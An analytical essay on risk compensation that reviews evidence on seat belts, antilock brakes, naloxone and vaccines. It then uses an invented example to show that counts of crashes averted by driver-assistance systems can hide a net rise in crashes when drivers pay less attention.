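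Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data on actual belt use in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Their results show how easily a researcher could wrongly conclude that people who wear belts compensate by taking more risk. In a simple comparison, a 1% increase in belt use went with a 0.11% increase in the death rate among car occupants, probably because people buckle up where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav allowed for permanent differences between states, the same increase went with a 0.05% fall. But belt use within a state can also rise because its roads have become more dangerous. When they isolated the changes in use that came from the laws, the fall was 0.13%.

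They applied the same method to deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and found no statistically significant effect. They reproduced some earlier findings of compensation, but these disappeared once they accounted for why people wear belts. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside them, so the test could have missed a small increase. It would also miss extra crashes that hurt only the driver, such as hitting a tree. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with an offset near 100%, because belts clearly saved lives inside cars and no matching rise in deaths appeared outside them.

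Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. The federal government's estimate was 5,536. With these figures, the formula gives an offset of between 46% and 73%. But if careless driving explained the whole gap, we would expect a clearer effect on pedestrian deaths. The government's estimate may have been too high. Cohen and Einav also point out that people who start wearing belts when use is already common may differ from those who started earlier, so the same increase in use might not save the same number of lives.

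Later data support the benefit to people in cars. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original estimates, added data from 1998 to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. They found that the effective laws were those that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. These laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications.

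Belts may still change how people drive. Vrolix describes a Dutch experiment by Janssen in which people who did not normally wear belts drove faster on a freeway when they had to wear one. A follow-up found that new wearers continued to drive faster and were more inclined to follow closely. Even a real increase in speed can cause far fewer deaths than the belt prevents.

### Antilock brakes and airbags

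Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They performed very well on test tracks and seemed likely to prevent many crashes. They are also a good candidate for risk compensation, because drivers can feel what they do.

The best-known evidence comes from taxis in Munich. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without antilock brakes. This avoided a problem in most studies of car safety, which is that careful people may choose the safer car. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix reports that taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept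 their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. In a further year of records, they had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The result is close to what Wilde predicted, and the researchers designed the study to test his theory. But part of one taxi fleet is a small sample for measuring accidents, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The drivers also didn't need a target level of risk to behave as they did. The researchers thought drivers were compensating in six ways, including inattention caused by feeling safer, which is close to complacency, and overestimating how much the brakes could do in some conditions. A driver who overestimates his brakes may end up in more danger than he would knowingly accept.

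Two American studies found nothing similar. NHTSA lent people cars fitted with recording instruments, for one month with antilock brakes and one month without, and found no significant difference in any measure of how they drove. A month may not be long enough to learn what the brakes can do, and people may drive more carefully when they know someone is recording them. NHTSA also measured the speeds of passing cars and again saw no sign of adaptation. Being recorded is less likely to have affected those drivers, but speed is only one way to take a risk. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road to the airport and found that those with antilock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for the others.

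Vrolix describes a study by Evans and Gerrish that used crash records of two-vehicle collisions in five American states. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind could occur without anyone driving worse, because a car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less time to react, especially if that driver has ordinary brakes. On dry roads, cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving vehicle ahead of them, which gives more reason to suspect a change in driving. Across these studies, it is fairly clear that antilock brakes prevented fewer crashes than the track tests had suggested. It is much less clear how much of the shortfall came from drivers taking more risk, because drivers may also have used the brakes incorrectly.

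Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, with 6,234 yearly observations in total. During the study, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag. The researchers found that safety-conscious people were more likely to buy airbags, so they modeled the choice of car and the accidents together. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers were trading their extra safety for faster trips.

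The data do not support so firm a conclusion. Before weighting, the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Winston and colleagues estimate that an airbag reduced such accidents by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a reduction of nearly 70% to an increase of nearly 30%. They compare the 20% with an official forecast of up to 40%, which would make the offset 50%. But elsewhere they give 20% as the forecast for injuries and 40% as the forecast for deaths. Against the forecast for injuries, the offset is zero. They acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot rule out partial or even complete offset, but the standard error is also too large to rule out no offset at all.

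Two decades later, Maheshri and Winston argued that most research on car safety cannot answer the question. Crash tests show what a device does in a crash, but they include no driver who might drive differently because of it. Police reports include only trips that ended in a crash, so they can't show whether a device made crashes more or less common. Maheshri and Winston conclude that such studies have little value even outside policy. That seems too strong, because an engineer choosing between two seat belts needs to know which one works better in a crash. But the criticism applies directly to a count of rescues, which also starts from moments of danger and leaves out how often people get into them.

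### Reviving people after an overdose

The drug naloxone can revive someone who has stopped breathing after taking heroin or another opioid. Public health programs give it to drug users and their friends and families, and count how often people use it. *Opioid Overdose Prevention Programs Providing Naloxone to Laypersons* (Wheeler et al., 2015) surveyed American programs that had given naloxone kits to 152,283 people since 1996 and had received reports of 26,463 overdose reversals.

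This is a gross count of rescues, and few dispute that many of those revived would otherwise have died. But many overdoses are not fatal even without naloxone, and one person can be revived several times, so 26,463 reversals do not mean 26,463 fewer deaths. Economists asked whether naloxone also makes overdoses more common.

*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) describes two ways that access to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, might increase opioid abuse. A drug user who expects to be revived may take more, or take something stronger. Naloxone also keeps alive people who go on using opioids and can overdose again. Only the first is risk compensation, because the second would produce more overdoses even if nobody became less careful. It would be perverse to count a person's survival as a harm.

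Doleac and Mukherjee compared states that widened access to naloxone at different times. They found that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and more opioid-related theft, with no measurable reduction in deaths overall and a 14% increase in deaths in the Midwest. Rees and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, also compared states by the dates of their naloxone access laws, but found that the laws were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid-related deaths and no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

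Frank, Humphreys and Pollack (2018) answered Doleac and Mukherjee in *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?*, subtitled "The Case for Skepticism". One good reason for doubt is that the date of a law is a poor guide to how much naloxone reaches people who use drugs. Some programs handed it out for years beforehand, and some laws had little effect at first. Another is that fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, was spreading through the American drug supply in the same years and hit some regions much earlier than others. Fentanyl alone could therefore make deaths rise after a state widened access to naloxone.

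*Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution in Massachusetts* (Walley and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring the effect of the antidote itself. It compared 19 communities by how many people had enrolled in programs that taught them to respond to an overdose and gave them naloxone. Relative to communities where nobody had enrolled, death rates from opioid overdose were 27% lower where some people had and 46% lower where many had. Enrollment was not random, so the communities may have differed in other ways, but the findings are hard to reconcile with an offset of 100%. The result is also plausible because naloxone gives people little reason to take a larger dose. An unconscious person has to rely on someone else to give it, and being revived can put him straight into withdrawal.

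### When to expect compensation

The offset evidently varies between measures, so it would help to predict where it will be large. In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund reviewed the evidence on whether people "use up" the safety they are given and proposed four conditions. As Vrolix describes them, people are unlikely to compensate for a measure unless they notice it, it affects them physically or mentally, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so.

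Stock car racing meets all four of Hedlund's conditions. A driver wears his head-and-neck restraint, feels better protected, wants to win and decides how hard to push. When NASCAR made these restraints compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared but accidents per race increased, according to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison that the Fraser Institute quotes. An ordinary airbag is out of sight and doesn't change how the car feels, so under Hedlund's conditions drivers should compensate little for it. Antilock brakes fall in between, because the driver can feel them work. A Canadian experiment with 81 people, which Vrolix describes, suggests that noticing the protection matters a lot. People who had been shown the extra control that antilock brakes gave them drove faster around a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not.

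Hedlund wrote his list after much of this evidence was available, so the older studies are not an independent test of it. The list does give different predictions for the two kinds of automation in the car of the man who fell asleep.

A driver cannot notice automatic emergency braking on a normal trip. He may have the motive and freedom to look at his phone, but the system does not regularly make him feel protected, so the offset should be small. The offset could grow if a salesman demonstrates the brake or if it has stopped the car once or twice, because the driver then knows it is there.

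A car that steers itself meets every condition. The driver sees the wheel move and feels that steering no longer takes effort. He can gain by answering a message or resting his eyes, and he is free to do so unless the car stops him. Driver monitoring is meant to remove that freedom, so on Hedlund's account the offset should depend heavily on how well the monitoring works and how easily people can defeat it.

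The conditions may still underestimate the risk, because Hedlund wrote them for people who respond to protection by changing what they do. A driver's attention can fade after an hour with nothing to do, even if he has no wish to text or sleep. The conditions imply that he will remain careful, because he has no motive to compensate.

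## From rescues counted to harm avoided

The net effect of a driving system across a fleet depends on how many trips become risky when drivers have the system, how dangerous those trips are, and how often the car brakes in time. An invented example shows how these quantities combine.

### A million trips

Suppose drivers in a region make a million trips a year in cars with no driver assistance. On 10,000 of these trips, the driver dozes, texts or otherwise stops paying attention, and 1% of these risky trips end in a crash. The other 990,000 trips are ordinary, and 0.01% of them end in a crash. That makes 100 crashes on risky trips and 99 on ordinary ones, or 199 in total.

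Suppose the same drivers now have cars that steer themselves and brake in emergencies. The braking averts 70% of the crashes that would otherwise happen on risky trips. For simplicity, we assume it has no effect on ordinary trips. But because the cars steer themselves, more drivers stop paying attention, and risky trips rise to 40,000. Without the braking, 400 of these would end in a crash. The braking averts 280 of those crashes, and the other 120 happen. The remaining 960,000 trips are ordinary and bring 96 crashes, for a total of 216.

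The company can truthfully report 280 rescues, yet there are 17 more crashes than before.

The 10,000 trips that would have been risky in any car used to bring 100 crashes and now bring 30, so the system deserves credit for all 70 of those rescues. The other 210 rescues took place on the 30,000 trips that were risky only because of the system. Those trips would have brought 3 crashes if they had stayed ordinary, but they now bring 90, even after the rescues. The system therefore prevented 70 crashes and added 87, a net increase of 17.

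The 210 rescues don't add to that figure. They kept the crashes from induced risk to 90 instead of a possible 300, but without the system there would have been 3.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *N* be the number of trips, *R*₀ the number of risky trips without the system and *R*₁ the number with it. Let *p* be the chance that a risky trip ends in a crash if nothing intervenes, *q* the chance for an ordinary trip, and *e* the share of crashes on risky trips that the system averts. Then:

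crashes without the system = *pR*₀ + *q*(*N* − *R*₀)

crashes with the system = (1 − *e*)*pR*₁ + *q*(*N* − *R*₁)

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives the net effect:

net effect = *epR*₀ − (*R*₁ − *R*₀) × [(1 − *e*)*p* − *q*]

The term *epR*₀ is the number of rescues from pre-existing risk, 70 in the example. The rest is the number of induced risky trips multiplied by the danger each one adds. With the system, a risky trip has a 0.3% chance of ending in a crash, compared with 0.01% if it had stayed ordinary. The difference is 0.29 percentage points, or about one extra crash for every 345 induced trips.

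Each induced risky trip raises the gross count, *epR*₁, but lowers the net effect unless the system makes a sleeping driver as safe as an alert driver in an ordinary car. With these crash rates, the system would have to avert 99% of crashes on risky trips to do that, which is about as good as a driverless car has to be.

### How much induced risk cancels the benefit

Drivers may respond less strongly. If risky trips only double, to 20,000, the system makes 140 rescues and there are 60 + 98 = 158 crashes, 41 fewer than without it. The table gives the results for four levels of response, including no response.

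| Risky trips with the system | Rescues | Crashes | Crashes avoided | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 | 129 | 70 | 0% |
| 20,000 | 140 | 158 | 41 | 41% |
| about 34,100 | 239 | 199 | 0 | 100% |
| 40,000 | 280 | 216 | −17 | 124% |

With an expected benefit of 70 prevented crashes, the offset is 1 − 41/70, or 41%, at 20,000 risky trips and 1 + 17/70, or 124%, at 40,000. The system breaks even at about 24,100 induced trips, which add 70 crashes. At that point the company would report 239 rescues, more than three times as many as when the system did the most good.

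As a rough rule, if ordinary trips are very safe, a system that averts a share *e* of crashes on risky trips loses its whole benefit when the number of risky trips grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *e*). Risky trips would have to double to cancel the benefit of a system that averts half of such crashes, and rise roughly tenfold for one that averts 90%. The same rule gives the 82% break-even figure for seat belts.

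A rising gross count can be good news. Suppose that risky trips stay at 40,000 and better software prevents 75% of the crashes that would otherwise happen on them. Rescues rise from 280 to 300, crashes fall from 216 to 196, and the system now does slightly more good than harm. All 20 extra rescues are improvements, because nobody's behavior changed between the two versions. If the count had risen by 20 because more drivers fell asleep, crashes would have gone up, so we can't tell from the count alone which of the two happened.

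The rest of the company's log is not enough to determine the system's net effect on crashes either. In the example with 40,000 risky trips, a perfect log would contain 280 rescues and 216 crashes. If all 40,000 trips would have been risky without the system, there would have been 496 crashes without it, so it prevented 280. If none would have been risky without the system, there would have been only 100 crashes, so it added 116. Every figure in between is also possible, depending on *R*₀, which describes cars that the log does not cover.

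### The effect with and without the change in behavior

Vaccine researchers face a similar problem because people who know they are protected may meet more people or stop wearing masks. In *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023) point out that most vaccine trials are designed to exclude this response. Participants don't know whether they received the vaccine or a placebo, so the vaccine can't change their behavior by making them feel safe, and the trial measures its immunological effect. People vaccinated outside a trial do know, and Stensrud and colleagues argue that policy makers need the *total effect*, which is the combined effect of getting the vaccine and knowing about it.

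For the car, the total effect is an increase of 17 crashes, which is the net effect with the sign reversed. The equivalent of the blinded trial would be to test the braking on drivers who do not know they have it. This test would show that the braking averts 70% of crashes on risky trips, which is correct but leaves out the 30,000 extra risky trips. Engineers could in principle hide an emergency brake from drivers, but not automatic steering, because drivers would notice the wheel turning by itself.

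Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour*. In it, 30% of people have many social contacts without the vaccine, and 70% do with it. The vaccine cuts the chance of disease from 35% to 21% among people with many contacts, and from 25% to 14% among the rest. So 28% of people would fall ill without the vaccine and 18.9% with it, which means it prevents 32.5% of cases. If vaccinated people had kept their old habits, 16.1% would have fallen ill and the vaccine would have prevented 42.5% of cases. Gonçalves and colleagues call the effect with habits unchanged the *natural direct effect*. The offset, in the sense used for cars, is about 24%.

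The natural direct effect of the driving system is 70 crashes avoided, which is how many it would prevent if drivers behaved as they would have without it. The gross count of 280 is the effect of the braking when drivers behave as they do with the system. It is the right number for an engineer considering removing the braking from cars whose drivers already rely on the steering, since that would add 280 crashes, but not for anyone deciding whether people should have the system at all.

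One can also split the total effect more finely. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way method by VanderWeele, which separates what a treatment does by itself, what it does by changing behavior, and what it does through combinations of the two. Applied to the 40,000 risky trips, it gives:

- 0 crashes from the system's effect on trips that are ordinary
- 70 fewer from rescuing people who would have taken the risk anyway
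- 210 fewer from rescuing people on induced risky trips
- 297 more from the induced behavior itself, before any rescue

These add up to 17 more crashes. The total includes the 210 rescues as a benefit, but a company that wants credit for them also has to accept the 297 crashes that the induced behavior would have caused.

### Measuring the total effect

The direct way to find the total effect is to give the protection to people chosen at random, tell them they have it, and compare the harm in that group with the harm in a group without it. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) did this for a daily pill that protects against HIV in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*. Earlier trials had used placebos, so they could not show whether men who knew they were protected would take enough extra sexual risk to undo the benefit. The PROUD trial enrolled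 544 gay and other men who have sex with men at 13 English clinics. About half received the pill at once, the rest were due to receive it after a year, and all of them knew which group they were in.

Three men in the first group became infected, compared with 20 in the second. The infection rate per year of follow-up was 86% lower in the first group (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%), a larger reduction than in any of the placebo trials. Some men who took the pill seemed to take more risks, but the net result already includes any harm this did to them, so McCormack and colleagues did not have to decide which men would have had unprotected sex without the pill.

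They also compared rates of other sexually transmitted infections, which the pill does not prevent, and found no difference between the groups. A large increase in risky sex should have raised those rates. *Using NonTargeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation (2026)* applies the same check to vaccines against human papillomavirus, which protect against only some strains. If vaccinated people catch more of the other strains, they have probably changed their behavior. Research on seat belts used pedestrian deaths in a similar way. An evaluator of driver assistance could look at crashes that the braking cannot avert, such as some side collisions at junctions, although this would miss drivers who take the extra risk only on highways.

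A trial of driver assistance would have to be much larger than the HIV trial because crashes are so rare. With a million trips in each group, the difference in crashes would typically vary by about 20 through chance alone, which is more than the difference of 17 the trial would need to detect. The trial would need around 11 million trips in each group to have a good chance of detecting the harm, and more if a few drivers account for many of the crashes.

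Risky trips are far more common than crashes, so a trial could measure a change in risky trips much more cheaply than a change in crashes. Ten thousand trips in each group would include about 100 risky ones without the system and 400 with it, a difference that would be easy to detect. The researchers would need cameras in both groups' cars. They could then put the two counts into the formula, along with an estimate of how dangerous the risky trips are. The answer would depend on that estimate, whereas a count of crashes in a large enough trial would not.

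### Comparing risky trips with risky trips

Comparing crash rates per risky trip is no substitute for such a trial, because it leaves out the system's effect on the number of risky trips. In this example, 1% of risky trips end in a crash without the system and 0.3% do with it. The 70% fall is a fair measure of how well the braking works, but it would be the same with 10,000 risky trips or 400,000.

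The comparison can also make the braking look effective when it isn't. Suppose the system prevents no crashes, and the 30,000 induced risky trips are milder than the old ones because most of these drivers only glance at their phones. If 0.4% of the milder trips end in a crash, the 40,000 risky trips bring 100 + 120 = 220 crashes, a rate of 0.55%. The rate has almost halved only because the added trips are milder, even though the system has added 117 crashes and prevented none.

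Statisticians call this conditioning on a *post-treatment variable*, something the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use the example of a civics class meant to get more people to vote. Suppose an analyst compares students who have little interest in politics after taking the class with equally uninterested students who never took it. If the class worked, the first group is made up of the students who are hardest to reach, while the second includes many whom the class would have won over. The class can then appear to reduce voting when it increased it. Montgomery and colleagues explain that the error can go in either direction and be of any size. They found post-treatment conditioning in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and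 2014.

Crash rates per mile with the system switched on have a related weakness. Suppose all trips are the same length. In one year, drivers use the system on 100,000 trips, of which 20,000 are risky. There are 60 crashes on the risky trips and 8 on the ordinary ones, a rate of 0.068% per trip. A few years later, drivers use it on 400,000 trips, of which 40,000 are risky. There are now 120 crashes on the risky trips and 36 on the ordinary ones, a rate of 0.039%. The company could announce that crashes per mile with the system on had fallen by 43%. But crashes across all million trips taken each year, with or without the system, rose from 158 to 216, with no change in the software. The rate fell because drivers used the system on many more ordinary trips.

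### Sorting trips by what would have happened

To compare similar trips, an analyst would have to group them by something the system cannot change. The statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way to do this in 2002, which the course slides *Principal Stratification (2018)* summarize. Applied here, their method groups trips into *principal strata* according to whether each trip would be risky without the system and whether it would be risky with it. An analyst can observe only one of these facts for any trip, but the trip's stratum is the same whether or not the car has the system. Any difference in outcomes within a stratum is therefore an effect of the system.

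| When the driver would take the risk | Trips | Crashes without the system | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In either car | 10,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Only with the system | 30,000 | 3 | 90 |
| In neither car | 960,000 | 96 | 96 |
| All trips | 1,000,000 | 199 | 216 |

The table shows that drivers who would have taken the risk anyway are much safer with the system, while those who take it only because of the system are 30 times as likely to crash as before. A single net figure doesn't show this difference, and it could be the same for two systems that affect these groups very differently.

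The example also assumes that no trips are risky only without the system, which statisticians call *monotonicity*. This may be false for a car that monitors its driver, because an alert might wake someone who would otherwise have dozed. Suppose that alerts make 5,000 trips ordinary that would have been risky without the system, and that the system makes 35,000 other trips risky. There are still 40,000 risky trips, 280 rescues and 216 crashes. But only 35 of the rescues are now from pre-existing risk, and the system also prevents about 50 crashes by keeping people alert. None of those 50 would appear in a count of rescues, because the car never had to brake.

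Even with monotonicity, nobody can sort all the trips. A risky trip in a car without the system must belong to a driver who would take the risk in either car, but a risky trip in a car with the system could be pre-existing or induced. Medical trials present the same difficulty. The slides on principal strata describe a trial of 336 intensive-care patients on ventilators. Doctors regularly interrupted sedation for some of the patients, and 58% of that group survived, compared with 39% of the others. A researcher who compared the survivors' mental abilities would be comparing unlike groups, because the treated survivors would include some patients who would have died without the treatment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* describes the same kind of mixture in a trial of telecare for older people.

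A randomized trial would show the size of each group of drivers, since 1% of trips would be risky without the system and 4% with it. A quarter of the risky trips with the system are therefore pre-existing. Concluding that a quarter of the rescues also occur on pre-existing risky trips requires the further assumption that induced and pre-existing risky trips are equally dangerous, at least among similar drivers. Statisticians call assumptions of this kind *principal ignorability*, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability (2026)* explains that they generally cannot be tested from the data.

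The result depends heavily on this assumption. If an induced risky trip had half the danger of a pre-existing one, the system would make 175 rescues, and 70 of them, or 40%, would be from pre-existing risk. There would be 171 crashes, so the system would avoid 28 instead of adding 17. An induced trip could also be more dangerous than a pre-existing one, for example, if a driver who would have nodded off for seconds sleeps for ten minutes.

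Some statisticians doubt that principal strata are much use for decisions. According to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, effects within these strata apply to an unknown part of the population, which may be small or nonexistent, and identifying them requires assumptions that no experiment could disprove. This is a good reason not to base a safety score on a guess about which drivers would have dozed anyway, and the total effect doesn't require one. The strata remain useful for explaining how 280 rescues and 17 extra crashes can both be true, and for working out which drivers a company should try to keep from using the system.

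### Compared with emergency braking alone

So far the baseline has been a car with no assistance. But the system's rescues come from its emergency braking, which a car can have without steering itself. Suppose emergency braking alone averts the same 70% of crashes on risky trips and doesn't lead drivers to take extra risks, since they rarely notice it. Then there would be 10,000 risky trips and 30 + 99 = 129 crashes.

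| What the cars have | Risky trips | Crashes | Against no assistance | Against emergency braking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 10,000 | 199 | – | 70 more |
| Emergency braking alone | 10,000 | 129 | 70 fewer | – |
| Full system, mild response | 20,000 | 158 | 41 fewer | 29 more |
| Full system, strong response | 40,000 | 216 | 17 more | 87 more |

With the mild response, a company can truthfully say that its system avoids 41 crashes compared with a car without the system. A critic can also truthfully say that it causes 29 compared with a car that has only the same braking, which would have avoided 70.

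On these assumptions, the full system can never reduce harm more than its emergency braking would alone. Both products make the same 70 rescues from pre-existing risk, so they differ only in the harm from induced trips. The offset expresses that harm as a share of the 70 rescues, which is 41% for a harm of 29 and 124% for a harm of 87. If emergency braking also led some people to take more risks, its advantage would shrink, but it would still do better as long as it induced fewer risky trips than the full system.

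The full system can do better than emergency braking alone only if its steering or speed control prevents crashes that the braking would not. Suppose the full system also makes ordinary trips safer, perhaps by keeping alert drivers from drifting out of their lane. With 20,000 risky trips, it would have to prevent about 30% of the crashes on ordinary trips to match emergency braking alone. With 40,000, it would have to prevent about 18% to match a car with no assistance and about 91% to match emergency braking alone. Ordinary trips far outnumber risky ones, so a modest improvement in their safety can outweigh a lot of induced risk. But if emergency braking also makes ordinary trips safer, the full system has to beat that improvement as well.

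This comparison is possible in practice because crash-avoidance features usually come with partial automation, but manufacturers also sell them separately (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2024). *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined whether partial automation reduces crashes beyond what emergency braking and lane departure prevention already achieve, and found no convincing evidence that it does. The comparison is fair only if both sets of cars have the same emergency braking. Cicchino left rear-end crashes out of the BMW analysis because the cars with partial automation also had more capable emergency brakes, and the analysis could have credited partial automation with crashes that the better brakes prevented.

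Companies and researchers disagree about which baseline to use. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy (2026)* notes that figures for the average driver include many older cars with no safety technology, and that Teslas driven manually with their safety features active might be a better comparison for FSD. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compared the company's driverless cars both with all drivers and with drivers of recent cars that have driver assistance. The Mercatus Center, which studies regulation, advises US agencies to compare every alternative with the baseline, and to use more than one baseline when they are unsure what would happen otherwise.

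The decision being made usually narrows the choice of comparison. Someone trading in an old car without assistance wants to compare the new car with the old one, and 158 crashes is better than 199. A regulator deciding whether to allow self-steering in cars that already have emergency braking should start from 129. A company considering stricter driver monitoring should compare its system with and without the change, which may keep most of the convenience while leading to fewer risky trips. The comparison is harder for a regulator who wants to withdraw a system that people have used for years, because drivers used to looking at their phones may keep doing so in a car that no longer steers.

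### What the example leaves out

The example keeps the number of trips fixed, so every induced risky trip replaces an ordinary one. Without the system, however, some drivers would have stayed in a hotel or taken a train. If all 30,000 induced trips were new, they would bring 90 new crashes, and the system would add 20 crashes overall instead of 17. The change is small because ordinary trips are so safe, but it would be larger if the system also led people to make many more ordinary trips.

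These figures treat all crashes as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. If a crash with a sleeping driver did three times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 17 extra crashes would be equivalent to 57 extra ordinary crashes. On the other hand, automatic braking often slows a car without stopping it in time. The example counts this as an ordinary crash, although the driver may survive an impact that would have killed him without the braking. A tally of rescues would also miss that benefit, so a company that reports only averted crashes may understate how much harm its brakes prevent.

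The biggest omission is what people gain besides safety, as Henderson also objected to Peltzman. Drivers on the 30,000 induced trips rested, answered messages or got home when they would otherwise have stopped for the night, and drivers on ordinary trips had less work to do. Such gains might justify 17 extra crashes, but that is easier to accept when the person hurt is the one who chose to look away. Some of the crashes will involve other people, who got none of the rest or convenience.

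## What driver assistance does to drivers and to crash rates

In the million-trip example, the result depended mainly on how many more drivers stopped paying attention once their cars steered and braked for them. Some researchers study this by recording what drivers do when assistance is on. Others compare crash rates with and without it.

### Speed and attention

*Adaptive cruise control* holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Partial automation adds continuous steering. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) followed 40 Boston-area drivers for four weeks and found that they were 24% more likely to speed when they used adaptive cruise control. This fits Peltzman's theory, because the driver picks the speed and may pick a higher one when the system manages the gap ahead. But drivers also choose when to switch the system on,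 so some of the difference may come from the kind of driving they used it for.

IIHS estimated that the extra speed raised the risk of a fatal crash by 10%. This figure comes from a model, and the study was far too small to observe such a change. If the 40 drivers covered 1,000 miles each, they drove 40,000 miles, while Americans drove about 90 million miles for each traffic death in 2025, going by the rate in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*. The speed-based estimate also leaves out the system's benefits. Cicchino cites simulator and road studies in which people using adaptive cruise control kept longer gaps, tailgated less and braked harshly less often. A driver who goes slightly faster but stays farther back may be at no greater risk.

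With partial automation, the greater concern is attention. Cicchino cites six studies, published between 2016 and 2021, in which drivers using these systems did other tasks more often than when they drove manually, or looked away from the road more often and for longer. This is good evidence that the systems change what drivers do, but comparing driving with the system on and off can exaggerate the induced risk. A driver who wants to answer a message may wait until the car is steering itself. If he would otherwise have answered it while steering by hand, the system has not added a distraction but moved it to what may be a safer moment. To measure induced risk, researchers would have to compare his total distraction in a car with the system, including when it is off, with his total in a car without it.

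Other findings are also hard to translate into crash rates. Kim and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, found that misuse is common in dangerous moments while a system is on. We would expect this if misuse causes danger, but a sample of dangerous moments does not show how common misuse is the rest of the time. LeBlanc and colleagues found that Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard when using Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation, than when driving manually in similar conditions. They may have met fewer dangers, but a driver who isn't looking also brakes hard less often, because he doesn't see the reason to.

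How long people have used a system probably matters too. Drivers are likely to become more complacent the longer a system works without failing, so a study of their first month with it could underestimate how inattentive they will become. But new users may also misunderstand what the system can do and learn its limits later.

### Drivers filmed asleep

One Tesla owner told NBC News that he sleeps while FSD is running. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. Popa (2026) reports that NBC found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of Tesla owners asleep or not paying attention, along with 13 citations to drivers in California. Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos to NHTSA. The article's title, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, overstates this, because the 43 include people who were distracted but awake. Krishnamoorthi's office says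 only that the videos appear to show drivers asleep or disengaged.

The videos and citations are good evidence that people sleep at the wheel of Teslas on public roads and that Tesla's driver monitoring does not always stop them. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed or how many miles other owners drove attentively. The 17 videos from 2026 also do not show that it is becoming more common, because more people may be using FSD or looking out for sleeping drivers and posting videos of them.

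The videos provide a little more evidence about whether the risk is induced. Any video that shows a driver asleep for several minutes at highway speed must involve automatic steering, since without it the car would soon have left its lane. The owner who spoke to NBC is a clearer case. If he sleeps because the system has improved, as his remark suggests, his risk is induced. But he is one man, and reporters looking for drivers who sleep would find people like him even if they were rare.

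A crash investigation can provide stronger evidence about a single case than a video, because it can connect the driver's reliance on the system to actual harm. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios. But crash investigations leave out the drivers whom the same system saved, just as a company's count of rescues leaves out the harms.

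### How a comparison can hide a change in behavior

Researchers compare crash rates to find out whether such harms outweigh the benefits. The denominator they choose affects how much of a change in behavior they can see.

Suppose that each year a group of cars without emergency braking hits the vehicle ahead 100 times and is hit from behind 100 times. Emergency braking would halve the crashes with the vehicle ahead if nobody drove differently. But drivers who have it travel 10% more miles. They also pay less attention, which would make them hit the vehicle ahead 20% more often per mile if the car did not brake for them. And they stop so abruptly that others hit them from behind 10% more often per mile. They now hit the vehicle ahead 100 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 66 times a year, and others hit them from behind 100 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 121 times.

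| What the researcher divides by | Without braking | With braking | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 100 crashes | 66 crashes | 34% |
| Miles driven | 100 crashes | 60 crashes for the same miles | 40% |
| Times others hit the car from behind | 100 ÷ 100 = 1 | 66 ÷ 121 = 0.55 | 45% |

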